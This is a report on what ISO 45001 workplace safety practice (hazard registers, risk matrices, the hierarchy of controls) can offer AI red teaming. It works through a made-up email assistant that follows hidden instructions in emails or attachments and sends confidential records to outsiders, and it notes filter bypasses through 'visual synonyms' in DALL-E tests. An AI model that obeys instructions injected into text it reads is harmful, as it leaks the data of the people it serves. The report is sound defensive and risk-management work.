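# What workplace safety management can offer AI red teaming programs

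## How a workplace safety system and an AI red teaming program work

Occupational health and safety (OHS) management is the work employers do to keep jobs from injuring people or making them ill. Many organizations run it as a system, a standing set of policies, roles and routines for finding dangers to workers, controlling them and checking that they stay controlled. The international standard for such systems is ISO 45001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, first published in March 2018. AI red teaming is a much younger practice in which people or programs act as adversaries and try to make an AI system misbehave, so that its developer learns of a weakness in time to fix it.

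The people who run a workplace safety system or an AI red teaming program must keep finding what could go wrong in a changing operation, decide which problems matter most, make sure someone fixes them, and check whether the fixes worked. Safety managers have long had written standards for this. OHSAS 18001, the forerunner of ISO 45001, came out in 1999 and had some 160,000 certifications by the end of 2015, according to the Chartered Quality Institute's *ISO 45001:2018* (2018), a plain-English guide for safety professionals and auditors. OpenAI began using outside red teamers for its major releases only in 2022, with the image generator DALL-E 2. How much of the older system can red teaming programs adopt, and how far does an intelligent opponent, who studies the defenses and changes tactics, weaken the comparison?

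### Hazard, risk and control

In a car-parts factory, a worker lays a sheet of steel on the lower half of a stamping press, and the upper half comes down and shapes it. The descending half is a hazard. ERA's *Hazard*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces the ISO 45001 definition of a hazard as a "source with a potential to cause injury and ill health". Because the definition requires only potential, the press is a hazard from the day it starts running, even if it never hurts anyone.

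Risk differs from hazard, though everyday speech tends to blur the two. ISO defines risk as the combination of the likelihood of a hazardous event or exposure and the severity of the harm that could follow, a definition that ERA's *Occupational health and safety risk / OH&S risk* also reproduces. The press would crush any hand caught under it, so the severity is high for every worker, but the likelihood varies. A worker who feeds the press by hand six hundred times a shift runs a far greater risk than a technician who reaches in once a month with the power off, although both face the same hazard.

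A control is any measure that removes the hazard or reduces the risk. The factory could put a guard around the press, fit a switch that takes both hands to operate, or train people to keep clear. ISO 45001 ranks controls, with removing the hazard at the top and personal protective equipment at the bottom.

### The plan-do-check-act cycle

ISO based its safety standard, ISO 45001 (*Occupational health and safety management systems*, 2018), on a loop with four steps: plan, do, check, act. An organization can run the loop on its whole safety system or on a single element, such as its emergency drills. The binding requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the loop fairly closely.

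Clauses 4 and 5 cover what happens before the loop begins. The organization identifies its circumstances, the people with a stake in its safety, and the boundaries of the system. Top management accepts accountability for the results. Managers consult workers, which means seeking their views before deciding, and workers also participate, which means taking part in the decision.

In planning (clause 6), the factory must look for hazards wherever its people work, including places it only partly controls. It then assesses the risk from each hazard with existing controls taken into account, so it rates the press with the guard on. It must document its method and criteria for these assessments. It must also consider risks to the safety system itself, such as a budget cut that leaves nobody to inspect the guards. Then it works out which laws apply, sets objectives and decides what to do about the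 risks that need action.

The "do" step covers clauses 7 and 8. Clause 7, on support, covers resources, competence, communication and records. Under clause 8, on operation, the factory puts its controls in place and runs them. Two of the operational requirements will matter a good deal for AI. The first is management of change. The factory needs a process that keeps the safety system intact when it brings in a new product, machine or way of working, or when somebody learns something new about a hazard. The second concerns suppliers. A company may hire a contractor to run the press, but it cannot "contract out" its responsibilities, as the Chartered Quality Institute puts it. Clause 8 also requires the factory to prepare for emergencies and test its plans.

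Checking (clause 9) has three parts. The factory monitors and measures its performance against indicators it has chosen. It audits itself at planned intervals, using auditors who were not involved in the process they are auditing. Top management periodically reviews the whole system, looking at trends in incidents, audit results, objectives and what workers have reported.

Acting (clause 10) deals with what has gone wrong. Suppose an inspector finds that the night shift has been propping the guard open. The factory first makes the press safe, then looks for the root cause, which may be that the guard slows the work so much that nobody can meet the quota with it shut. It also checks whether the same thing is happening at other machines. It assesses the risks of any change before making it, checks afterwards whether the change worked, and keeps a record of both steps. It then uses what it has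 learned in the next round of planning.

### What the standard fixes and what it leaves open

ISO 45001, an international workplace safety standard, sets no specific criteria for safety performance and does not prescribe the design of the safety management system, according to its scope clause. In the introduction, ISO warns that adopting the standard will not by itself guarantee fewer injuries. Two factories with very different injury rates can therefore both conform, provided each obeys the law, carries out the standard's routines and works to improve.

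The freedom extends to most of the details. Many of the requirements include the words "as appropriate", and ISO's *Occupational health and safety management systems* (2023), the companion guidance numbered ISO 45002, explains that this phrase lets the organization decide what to do. "As applicable" is stricter and means that if something can be done, it should be. The factory chooses its own method for rating risks, which need not involve an elaborate scoring table, and decides which indicators to measure and when. It may knowingly accept a risk and only monitor it. The Chartered Quality Institute advises auditors that even missing an objective is not a breach, as long as the organization finds out why it fell short and uses the chance to improve.

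An organization can borrow parts of the ISO standard to improve its practice, but it can claim conformity only if it meets every requirement. The standard is voluntary, as the certification body DQS points out, although many large buyers now demand a certificate from their suppliers. An AI developer could borrow the standard's routines and duties, but the standard doesn't include a threshold to adopt.

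A second edition of ISO 45001 is being prepared. The catalogue entry for ISO (2018) lists the first edition as current, after a review in 2024, but due for revision. The draft was out for consultation from June 16 to September 8, 2026, according to *Revision of ISO 45001:2027*, a timetable from the Swiss certification body SQS. SQS expects a final draft no earlier than the end of 2026 and publication no earlier than April 2027. The certification company DNV thinks the second half of 2027 is more likely.

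DNV calls the changes moderate. Several affect parts of the system that a red teaming program might copy. The draft adds new and changing technologies and work through digital platforms to the list of things to consider when looking for hazards. Organizations will have to document the results of their risk assessments as well as the methods, which the Chartered Quality Institute thought the 2018 text already required. A new clause covers the planning of changes, though it adds little to the existing requirements. The drafters have also dropped the general definition of "risk" and substantially rewritten that of "OH&S risk", so the wording above may apply only to the first edition. Under the scope text in CEN's *prEN ISO 45001* (2026), the European version of the draft, the standard still neither sets performance criteria nor prescribes a design.

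### A red teaming campaign, from scope to retest

The term "red team" comes from the US military, which used it as early as the 1960s for people playing the Soviet side in exercises against an American "blue team". Computer security specialists adopted the term for examining a system as an attacker would. For AI, the most quoted definition comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order defines AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...", most often by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. These flaws include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behavior and the potential for misuse.

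*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI organizes red teaming with outside experts. The paper calls each round a campaign, meaning a bounded effort to test a particular model, product or issue.

The campaign starts when OpenAI's staff choose which areas to test. They usually make the first choice because they have seen the early results and know which abilities are likely to have grown. For the language model GPT-4, they gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they focused more on misleading pictures and biased representation. The chosen areas determine which experts join the team, and those experts may then expand or refine the list.

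The next step is the threat model, an account of who might cause harm with the system and how. Ahmad and colleagues summarize it as a question for each area: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Testers need to know whose role they are playing, since the likely culprits and their skills will differ between a campaign on election misinformation and one on dangerous chemistry.

OpenAI then decides which version of the model testers can access. An early version without safeguards shows the model's underlying capabilities, but it is awkward to use, and its flaws may be gone by release. A version with some or all of its safeguards shows whether those safeguards work. Only the released product has everything in place, including monitoring and enforcement, but by then the public is using it too. Because testing each version reveals something different, a result means little to readers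 who don't know which one the testers used.

The attack may be manual, automated or a mixture. Manual testers write prompts, read the answers and try again. Automated testing uses another AI model or a set of templates to generate prompts in bulk, and sometimes a classifier (a program that sorts outputs into categories) to grade the results. Manual testers of the DALL-E systems found that "visual synonyms" (descriptions of something that only looks like the forbidden thing) got past the defenses against sexually explicit images. OpenAI strengthened those defenses before release.

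Each weakness that a tester demonstrates and records is called a finding. The record usually includes the prompt and the output (or the whole conversation), the category of the problem, a risk level on a fixed scale such as low, medium and high, and a note on how the tester chose that level.

Fixing a problem that red teamers find can take longer than expected, because someone first has to decide whether the behavior is wrong. After a campaign, OpenAI's staff sort the examples by whether an existing policy covers them. If none does, they have to write a new policy or change how they want the model to behave. The decision is sometimes easy. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, found that it occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Nobody wanted that, so OpenAI built a safeguard and a test that detects any departure from the approved voices.

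That test is an example of the last step. Human campaigns are slow and expensive, so OpenAI turns their findings into automated evaluations that it can rerun on later versions. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like the ones the red teamers wrote. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that writes DALL-E's image requests had refused each offending prompt or rewritten it sufficiently before DALL-E produced an image.

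Compared with the factory's cycle, this account is strong on the first half and thinner on the second. Ahmad and colleagues' list of key steps runs from choosing the team to synthesizing the data and creating evaluations, but does not include repair. They describe repairs that OpenAI made, but no rule about who must make them or by when. They also acknowledge that a campaign captures one moment while a model in production changes often, so an old finding may no longer apply and a new risk may have gone unnoticed. In their conclusion, they write that red teaming needs thresholds set from outside and some practice of accountability for the risks it finds.

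### The dispute over what the term covers

OpenAI's procedure is one of many called red teaming. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed the research literature and compared six exercises, including tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, GPT-4 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, as well as the public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. They found no agreement on what red teaming is for, how to do it or what to report afterwards.

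Some organizations ran a single round of red teaming, while others used early rounds to decide what to test next. Some had a specific target, such as risks to national security, but most looked for "harmful" behavior in general. This broad brief often failed to produce the intended variety, because testers short of time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easy to provoke and left the difficult attacks untried. Crowdworkers paid by the hour and given limited access also found different things from handpicked experts who had weeks to work.

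Reporting varied just as much. In three of the six cases, the organization published no specific examples of the harmful behavior it had found. Anthropic released a complete set of 38,961 attacks from one of its exercises, but in the other cases the public saw a selection or nothing, sometimes because the testers judged the details too dangerous to share. Feffer and colleagues concluded that invoking red teaming as an answer to every possible risk verges on "security theater", a show of protection that protects little. They acknowledge that they found the six cases by searching public reports, and that companies may do more than they report. The cases also reflect early practice, from 2023 and before. But regardless of the sample, if two companies both report that they red teamed a model, an outsider still cannot tell whether they did the same thing.

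*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that red teaming began as critical thinking about a whole operation but has narrowed to a search for flaws in individual models. It calls for red teams to examine a system's full life cycle and how models, users and their surroundings interact. OpenAI's account partly addresses this objection, since it distinguishes a model from the product around it and allows for tests of both. But both kinds of test examine something that already exists, much as a factory might look for hazards only after a press is running, when it has missed the chance to buy a different one.

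Feffer and colleagues quote an old warning from the security literature, in which Wood and Duggan insisted that red teaming "is not an audit", because people who believe they are being audited may share less about their weaknesses. Anyone who brings the routines of ISO 45001 into a red teaming program has to take this into account, since those routines include internal audits.

### Why look to safety engineering at all

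Feffer and colleagues responded to the confusion with a set of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. The questions for afterward cover how to judge whether the fix worked, who is in charge of making it, and what the mechanisms of accountability are. Under ISO 45001, a factory with a broken machine guard has to settle all of this routinely.

Some AI researchers had already turned to that tradition. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) drew up a hazard analysis for models that write software, such as OpenAI's Codex, because developers were about to deploy them widely while their effects on safety remained largely unexplored. The analysis covered social, political and economic hazards as well as technical ones. Pamela Mishkin later co-wrote OpenAI's account of external red teaming. The 2026 International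 AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, uses another idea from the same tradition called defense in depth, in which a developer layers several safeguards because any one of them may fail.

These two borrow a method of analysis and a principle of design, but neither proposes adopting a whole OHS management system. ISO 45001 mostly concerns the organization around such methods and principles: who keeps the list, who must act on it, and who checks. The table pairs each part of that organization with its nearest counterpart in red teaming.

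| Workplace safety system | AI red teaming program |
|---|---|
| Scope of the system (clause 4) | Scope of the campaign: model or product, version, areas to test |
| Consultation and participation of workers (clause 5) | Outside experts who help choose and test the areas |
| Hazard identification (clause 6) | Threat model and attack |
| Risk assessment (clause 6) | Risk level that the tester gives each finding |
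| Hazard register, the maintained list of known hazards | Record of findings |
| Controls (clause 8) | Safeguards in the model and in the product around it |
| Management of change (clause 8) | New tests when the model or product changes |
| Monitoring and measurement (clause 9) | Automated evaluations; attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed |
| Internal audit and management review (clause 9) | Review of the testing program; use of its results in release decisions |
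| Incident response and corrective action (clause 10) | Fix and retest |

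## Recording and ranking hazards

The factory with the stamping press records its hazards in a hazard register, usually a spreadsheet or database with one row per hazard. ISO 45001 doesn't prescribe a format, but a good row lets someone who has never seen the press understand the hazard, find the person responsible for it, and know when it is due for review.

### How a factory builds and keeps its register

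To find hazards to record, the safety manager watches how people actually do the job, asks what worries them, reads the manufacturer's manual, reviews records of injuries and near misses, and examines planned changes. These sources often turn up different hazards. For example, the injury log covers only dangers that have already hurt someone, while night-shift workers may know about a machine guard that is propped open but hasn't yet led to an injury.

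Each row needs a description, the controls already in place, a rating, any further action, an owner and a review date. A vague description makes the rest of the row unreliable. *What's right with risk matrices?* (Talbot, 2017) recommends naming the consequence, the asset at risk, the source of the danger and the event. The phrase "compromise of sensitive information" includes only the event and the asset. It could mean spying by a rival, a briefcase stolen from a car or an email sent to the wrong person, and these differ in likelihood, damage and what would prevent them.

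The manager often rates a risk twice, before and after adding a control. Pickering notes in *Risk Matrices*, a paper on workplace safety, that people rate it the second time to show that the control worked. The risk that remains is called the residual risk. The risk's owner should be someone who can spend money or stop the machine, which often rules out the person who spotted the problem. The owner looks at the risk again on the review date, even if nothing has happened.

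A factory can close an entry for good if it scraps the press. More often, "closed" means that the owner has finished the planned action and somebody has checked it. The press is still there, so the entry stays in the register with its next review date. The factory should reopen the entry if it introduces a new material, a faster production line or a different crew. It should also reopen the entry after an injury or near miss, including one at another plant with the same machine, or if an inspection finds the guard propped open. If the manager deletes closed entries, a successor may remove the guard without knowing why it is there.

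### Why a list of findings is not a register

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that can read and summarize their email, draft replies and send messages. A red team tests it and reports three findings. In the first, a stranger hides instructions in an email, and the assistant follows them and sends the stranger confidential material. In the second, the instructions are in an attached document. In the third, which involves no attacker, an employee asks the assistant to send a file to a colleague, and it picks an outside contact with a similar name.

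The team's three findings all concern one hazard. A single program can read private mail, takes in text from strangers and can send messages out, so it could send confidential information to the wrong person. Each finding is a demonstrated route to that harm. Similarly, a hand can end up under the press because someone propped the guard open, a sleeve caught or a colleague restarted the machine during cleaning. A manager who fixed the guard would be wrong to cross "crushed hand" off the register, because the other two causes would remain.

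A red team that tracks only findings can easily make that mistake. Its developers block the instructions in the email and mark the finding as fixed, although the attachment still works. Counting findings can also overstate the number of hazards, since forty prompts that lead to the same harm look like forty problems. And a hazard that nobody has tried to trigger yet doesn't appear on the list.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme from Microsoft's red team that helps separate the route from the harm. The scheme, called a threat model ontology, describes any attack or failure using a fixed set of parts: the system under test, the actor whom the testers imitate, the tactics, techniques and procedures used, the weakness that makes the attack possible, and the impact. A tactic is a stage of the attack, a technique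 is a method, and a procedure is the steps for reproducing it. The paper's example is an email assistant much like this one, in which a scammer's hidden instruction makes the assistant show the user a malicious link.

One operation may use several techniques, exploit several weaknesses and cause several impacts, and these do not always match one to one. Impact comes last in the scheme, but Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to start with it and work backward to the ways an adversary could cause it. Findings can be turned into a register the same way, with a row for each impact on each system and the techniques and weaknesses listed in that row. The actor need not be hostile, so the scheme covers the employee with the misdirected file as well as the scammer. The scheme does not include an owner for each risk. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have to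 develop the fixes, so the register needs to name an owner on the product side.

### Public lists as a source of entries

A company can look up known attack routes in ATLAS instead of thinking of every one itself. ATLAS is a public catalog of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, maintained by MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization. It has grown quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in the September 2025 version. By May 2026, a project at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) had helped develop or revise more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies, with much of the work on AI agents. The training organization EC-Council counts 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques.

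Because ATLAS is a catalog of methods, a company should use it to fill in the routes under each hazard. ATLAS can also help identify steps that many routes share. In February 2026, researchers at the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can complete tasks without constant supervision, to ATLAS techniques. They used the map to identify "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. For the email assistant, sending is a chokepoint because every route in the example has to pass through it.

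The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a security nonprofit, instead publishes lists of ten risks. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models starts with prompt injection, in which text that the model reads changes what it does. The list also includes disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which means giving the system more power than it needs. OWASP has since added a list for AI agents, which puts hijacking of the agent's goal first. These lists are useful for checking whether a register has gaps, but they make a poor template for one because they list different parts of the same hazard as separate entries. Prompt injection is a route, disclosure is a harm and excessive agency is a weakness, and all three belong in the single row for the email assistant.

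Both lists focus mostly on attackers, so the company should also read records of ordinary failures. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) searched the 1,256 entries in a public database of AI incidents, found 286 that had occurred at work, and matched 214 of these to particular job tasks. In about 83% of the matched incidents, the system had a trait that workers didn't want for the task, such as being imaginative when a lawyer needed it to be practical, and the incident would probably not have happened without that trait. A language model made these judgments from news reports, so the exact share deserves little weight. But the incidents are still useful leads, and a red team that thinks only about attackers could miss many of them.

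### One entry written out

Here is how the company might record the hazard. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The assistant can read confidential mail, takes in text from outsiders and can send messages without approval |
| Risk statement | An outsider's hidden instructions, or the assistant's own error, cause it to send client or staff records to the wrong person, which harms those people and exposes the company to claims |
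| System | Email assistant, version 3, with access to mail, attachments and contacts |
| Who could cause it | A scammer, a competitor, or an employee making an ordinary request |
| Known routes | A: instructions in an email (12 of 200 attempts succeeded). B: instructions in an attachment (31 of 200). C: confusion between similar names (3 of 500 staged requests) |
| Weaknesses | The model does not reliably separate its user's instructions from text it is reading; nobody checks the recipient |
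| Controls in place | Filter on incoming mail; log of all sent messages |
| Severity | 4 of 5: a serious leak that the company cannot undo |
| Likelihood | 4 of 5: any outsider can try, as often as they like |
| Evidence and confidence | Two rounds of testing; no known real case; medium confidence |
| Rating with present controls | High |
| Action | Product team to propose further controls by December 18, 2026, then retest all three routes |
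| Owner | Product manager, who has the authority to switch off sending |
| Next review | February 1, 2027 |
| Reopen if | The model, filter or permissions change; testers find a new route; a leak or near miss occurs here or with a similar product |
| Status | Open |

The test results do not give the likelihood directly. Route A worked in 6% of attempts, but an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt has an independent 6% chance, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%. The company doesn't know whether anyone will try. For route C, it would need to know how often employees write to people with similar names, which it can find in its own mail logs.

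The owner can see from the row that fixing route A alone won't be enough. The row doesn't include how to reduce the risk, because choosing a control is a separate decision.

### The risk matrix and Cox's objection

Once a register has dozens of rows, somebody has to decide which to deal with first. Many safety departments use a risk matrix for this. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* (Jensen, Bird and Nichols, 2022) describes it as a table with ordered categories of severity along one side and of likelihood along the other. The cell where a severity and a likelihood meet gives the level of risk. A separate text defines each category, since people disagree about what a word like "likely" means.

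Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analyzed these tables mathematically and found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can also give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

For example, a simple risk matrix might have two categories for likelihood and two for loss. A likelihood above 10% a year counts as high, and so does a loss above $100,000. A risk that is high on both is rated high, a risk that is high on one is rated medium, and a risk that is high on neither is rated low. The expected loss is the likelihood multiplied by the loss.

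| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | $1,000,000 | Medium | $90,000 |
| B | 11% | $110,000 | High | $12,100 |
| C | 50% | $5,000 | Medium | $2,500 |
| D | 9% | $90,000 | Low | $8,100 |
| E | 1% | $300,000 | Medium | $3,000 |

Risk A ranks below risk B although its expected loss is more than seven times as large. Risk A's likelihood is just below the cut-off, and in the matrix, a loss far above the severity cut-off ranks no higher than one just above it.

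Risks C, D and E illustrate Cox's finding that when likelihood falls as severity rises, a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that its ranking is worse than a random one. Of the three, D has by far the largest expected loss but the lowest rating, whereas a random ranking might put it first. The management blog Eight to Late (2009) notes in its account of Cox's paper that many situations combine frequent small problems with rare large ones. An AI red team's results could easily do the same, with many ways to get a rude answer and a few ways to get a mailbox full of client records.

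Talbot, who has helped build software for making risk matrices, accepts Cox's criticisms but still defends the matrix as a way to get people talking and to sort a long list into what needs attention now and what can wait. Talbot argues that the discussion may be worth more than the rating, and that it hardly matters whether a top-ten risk is third or fourth. Talbot adds that most of the faults arise only when people use the matrix alone, and that deciding how to spend the money is the manager's job.

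One of Talbot's hypothetical examples shows how discussion can improve a risk rating. A group rates the risk of someone slipping on water from a leaking kitchen pipe and suffering a minor injury. At first they call it unlikely. Then they check old incident reports and find that it has happened more than seven times in ten years, so they raise the rating from very low to low. The risk is still small, but a plumber costs little, so they may as well fix the leak at once. Hazards need not be fixed in the order of their ratings.

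The defense is weaker where a cut-off decides whether anyone acts. If the company treats only high risks this quarter, it will treat B and leave A waiting, however good the discussion was. Putting numbers on the categories doesn't solve the problem either. Adding the two scores can set different priorities from multiplying them, although Talbot, who adds them, maintains that the priorities would be the same. A risk with scores of 1 and 5 ranks above one with scores of 2 and 3 if you add (6 to 5), but below it if you multiply (5 to 6).

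*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomized online experiments with 2,699 participants in total. In these experiments, a matrix was not always better than plain text for presenting risks. People understood the matrix better when its labels made clear that the steps on a scale were unequal, for instance when each step was several times larger than the last.

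A risk matrix seems acceptable for a first sort of an AI hazard register, provided that the team writes its best estimates beside each rating and takes a second look at any hazard that is close to a cut-off or could cause a very large loss. Expected loss would be a better guide if the company had reliable figures for probability and loss, but it usually doesn't, and an expected loss calculated from invented figures is no better than a rating of "medium".

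### What evidence should rank AI findings

Software security teams have faced this problem on a much larger scale. By mid-November, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 new software vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic. The figures come from the security company VulnCheck, which credits AI with helping to find most of the vulnerabilities. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted exactly 100,222 by November 13 and had listed 1,363 in its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities for the year, a number equal to about 1.4% of the total.

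*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) explains that VulnCheck reached the same 1.4% for the first half of the year by dividing the number of flaws newly listed as exploited by the number published in that period. This ratio doesn't give the chance that attackers will use any given flaw, because some of the exploited flaws were older and attackers may yet exploit many of the new ones. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws and attacks, does not divide the two counts, partly because more organizations can now issue the official identifiers for flaws, which increases the number recorded without any change in what attackers do.

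The trends are more informative than the percentage. Garrity found that published flaws rose by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while newly exploited ones rose by only 10%. In *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, Hinton (2026) reports a similar gap found by security researchers at Cisco Talos. Published flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's catalog of exploited flaws rose by 37%. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 vulnerabilities, and attackers had already exploited one of them. The flaws that AI finds do not seem especially dangerous so far. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery.

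The number of flaws on a list depends heavily on how hard people have looked. The same must be true of AI red teaming, where a program can generate thousands of attack prompts. A hazard shouldn't rank higher in the register just because the team spent a week on it and collected two hundred successful prompts.

In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) ordered federal agencies to prioritize repairs by four factors: whether the system is exposed, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. In the worst cases, according to Cornelißen, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, by Microsoft security researchers Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), likewise recommends ranking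 by likelihood of exploitation, exposure and possible damage.

Three of CISA's factors apply easily to the email assistant. It is exposed, because anyone with an employee's address can send it text to read. Attacks are easy to automate, because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of addresses. The control an attacker would gain depends mostly on the assistant's permissions, so an assistant that can only draft messages would rate lower than one that can send them.

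Known exploitation is harder to judge because CISA's catalog covers only flaws with official identifiers, and a prompt that fools a model doesn't normally get one. Since September 2025, MITRE has graded each ATLAS technique by the evidence for its use. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting, and the higher grades require a demonstration on a realistic system or use by real attackers. The grade applies to a technique in general, though, so the company would still need its own logs and incident reports to learn whether anyone has tried the technique on its assistant.

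Even for ordinary software, the absence of known attacks is weak evidence of safety. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that VulnCheck set up decoy copies of a medical records system in November, and attackers began exploiting five of the system's flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving identifiers. Yet by December 4, none of the system's flaws was in CISA's catalog. When a register lists no known attacks, it should therefore also record whether the company looked for them and, if so, where.

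Parts of the product other than the AI model also need ranking. Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, including flaws in tools for building models and running agents. Some attackers stole login credentials or installed software to mine cryptocurrency. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that an outdated component in a video application let an attacker reach internal resources through a malicious file. The email assistant's row should include these routes of attack, even if the red team specializes in prompts.

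Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a traditional software vulnerability is usually reproducible and its severity is fairly simple to assess. With a generative model, however, the same prompt may work once and then fail, and the testers may not know why it worked or which other prompts would work. The team therefore has to repeat each attack and record the number of attempts, as in the sample entry. For some harms, it also needs a policy before anyone can assign a severity, as was the case at OpenAI.

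The ranking will not stay accurate for long. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, so an annual review would come too late for many software flaws. Attackers may also move to whatever the company has ranked low. For the email assistant, it seems sensible to start with a review every two or three months and an immediate one whenever its model or permissions change.

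## Choosing a fix and testing it again

The product team has until December 18, 2026 to propose further controls for the email assistant, according to its row in the register. The team could warn users, retrain the model, add a filter or remove the assistant's ability to send mail. Safety managers work through such options in a standard order called the hierarchy of controls.

### The hierarchy of controls

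CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US public health agency, sets out the widely used version from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). It has five levels, with the most effective first. For the stamping press, they might look like this:

1. **Elimination** removes the hazard. The factory redesigns the part so that nobody has to press it.
2. **Substitution** swaps in something safer. The factory replaces an old press that can't stop mid-stroke with one that can.
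3. **Engineering controls** keep the hazard away from people. The factory puts a guard around the press.
4. **Administrative controls** change how people work. The factory trains the operators, rotates them between jobs or slows the line.
5. **Personal protective equipment** is gear that the worker wears. Gloves protect against the sharp edges of the steel, though they wouldn't save a hand from the press.

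The upper three levels rank higher because they need little from the people they protect. A guard works for a tired operator as well as an alert one, but training helps only if the operator still follows it on the six-hundredth sheet of the shift. According to the CDC, the best engineering controls are also hard for users to tamper with and don't make the job more difficult. The factory's guard is easy to prop open, and the night shift wants to do so because the guard makes the job harder.

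Elimination and substitution are often the hardest changes to make to an existing process, but they may be the cheapest while people are still designing it. A red team that first sees a product the week before launch will struggle to get anything removed. People also forget to consider removal. The magazine Safety+Health describes an investigation of an incident at a sampling station. The investigation covers the worker's training, the protective gear and the station itself, and the magazine then asks whether anyone considered if the worker needed to take the sample at all.

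### Evidence for the ranking

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of 120 workplace safety measures, found in searches that ended in July 2015. The review found that engineering controls, which included elimination and substitution, reduced injuries more than other approaches. The effect was greater when workers didn't have to decide to use the control.

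Safer equipment seems to prevent more injuries when the old equipment is taken away. In two of the studies, hospitals trained staff to use needles with a built-in safety device and then removed the old needles. Needlestick injuries fell by 51% in one study and 80% in the other. A Texas hospital introduced safer syringes but left the old devices within reach, and injuries fell by 22%. The hospitals and devices differed, so removing the old needles may not explain the whole gap. Similarly, in a study of mobile lifts for moving patients, staff seldom used the lifts, and the reviewers saw little effect overall.

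There is much less evidence for the lower levels. The review reports results from only one study of administrative controls, on crime in liquor stores. Surgeons' double gloves and firefighters' uniforms both seemed to work, but the review counts them as engineering controls, while most safety managers would call them protective equipment. Only about a third of the studies were high quality. The review therefore supports putting engineering above training, but it can't confirm the order of all five levels.

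Training has a mixed record. A program for 4,000 US postal workers did not reduce injuries, but Swedish telephone repair workers who took a nearly eight-hour driving course had about 40% lower odds of an accident over two years. *In Search of Concrete Outcomes*, a review of safety education, found significant reductions in injuries in both randomized manufacturing trials it covered. Most of the successful manufacturing programs went beyond lectures or combined training with other measures.

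Healthcare has already tried to adopt the hierarchy of controls. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, classified 42 controls that teams at four British hospitals had planned. Thirty-five were administrative, six were engineering controls and one was a substitution. Liberati and colleagues argue that the ranking is too crude for hospitals, because it puts a lecture and a realistic simulation in the same category and ignores whether a control suits the hazard. If people make mistakes because they don't know a procedure, teaching them may work better than new equipment. The study didn't measure whether the controls worked, however, so the teams may instead have chosen badly.

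They do see some use for the hierarchy as a brainstorming prompt, and that seems the right way for a red team to use it. The team should look for options from the top down and favor controls that work without anyone's cooperation, but it still has to test whichever one it picks.

### Five ways to fix the email assistant

**Elimination** would mean removing the assistant's ability to send email. It would still write drafts, but an employee would have to send them, so hidden instructions could no longer make it email client records by itself. This would also keep an employee's file from going to someone with a similar name, provided the employee reads the address before sending. Employees would lose a feature they may want badly enough to connect their email to another tool the company hasn't tested.

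**Substitution.** A narrower tool could replace the assistant's general ability to send messages. For example, the assistant might only be able to accept or decline meetings, using fixed wording that has no room for confidential text. CDC warns that a substitute can bring new risks. A tool that can only reply to the message it is reading, for instance, could still send the records to a scammer if the scammer wrote that message.

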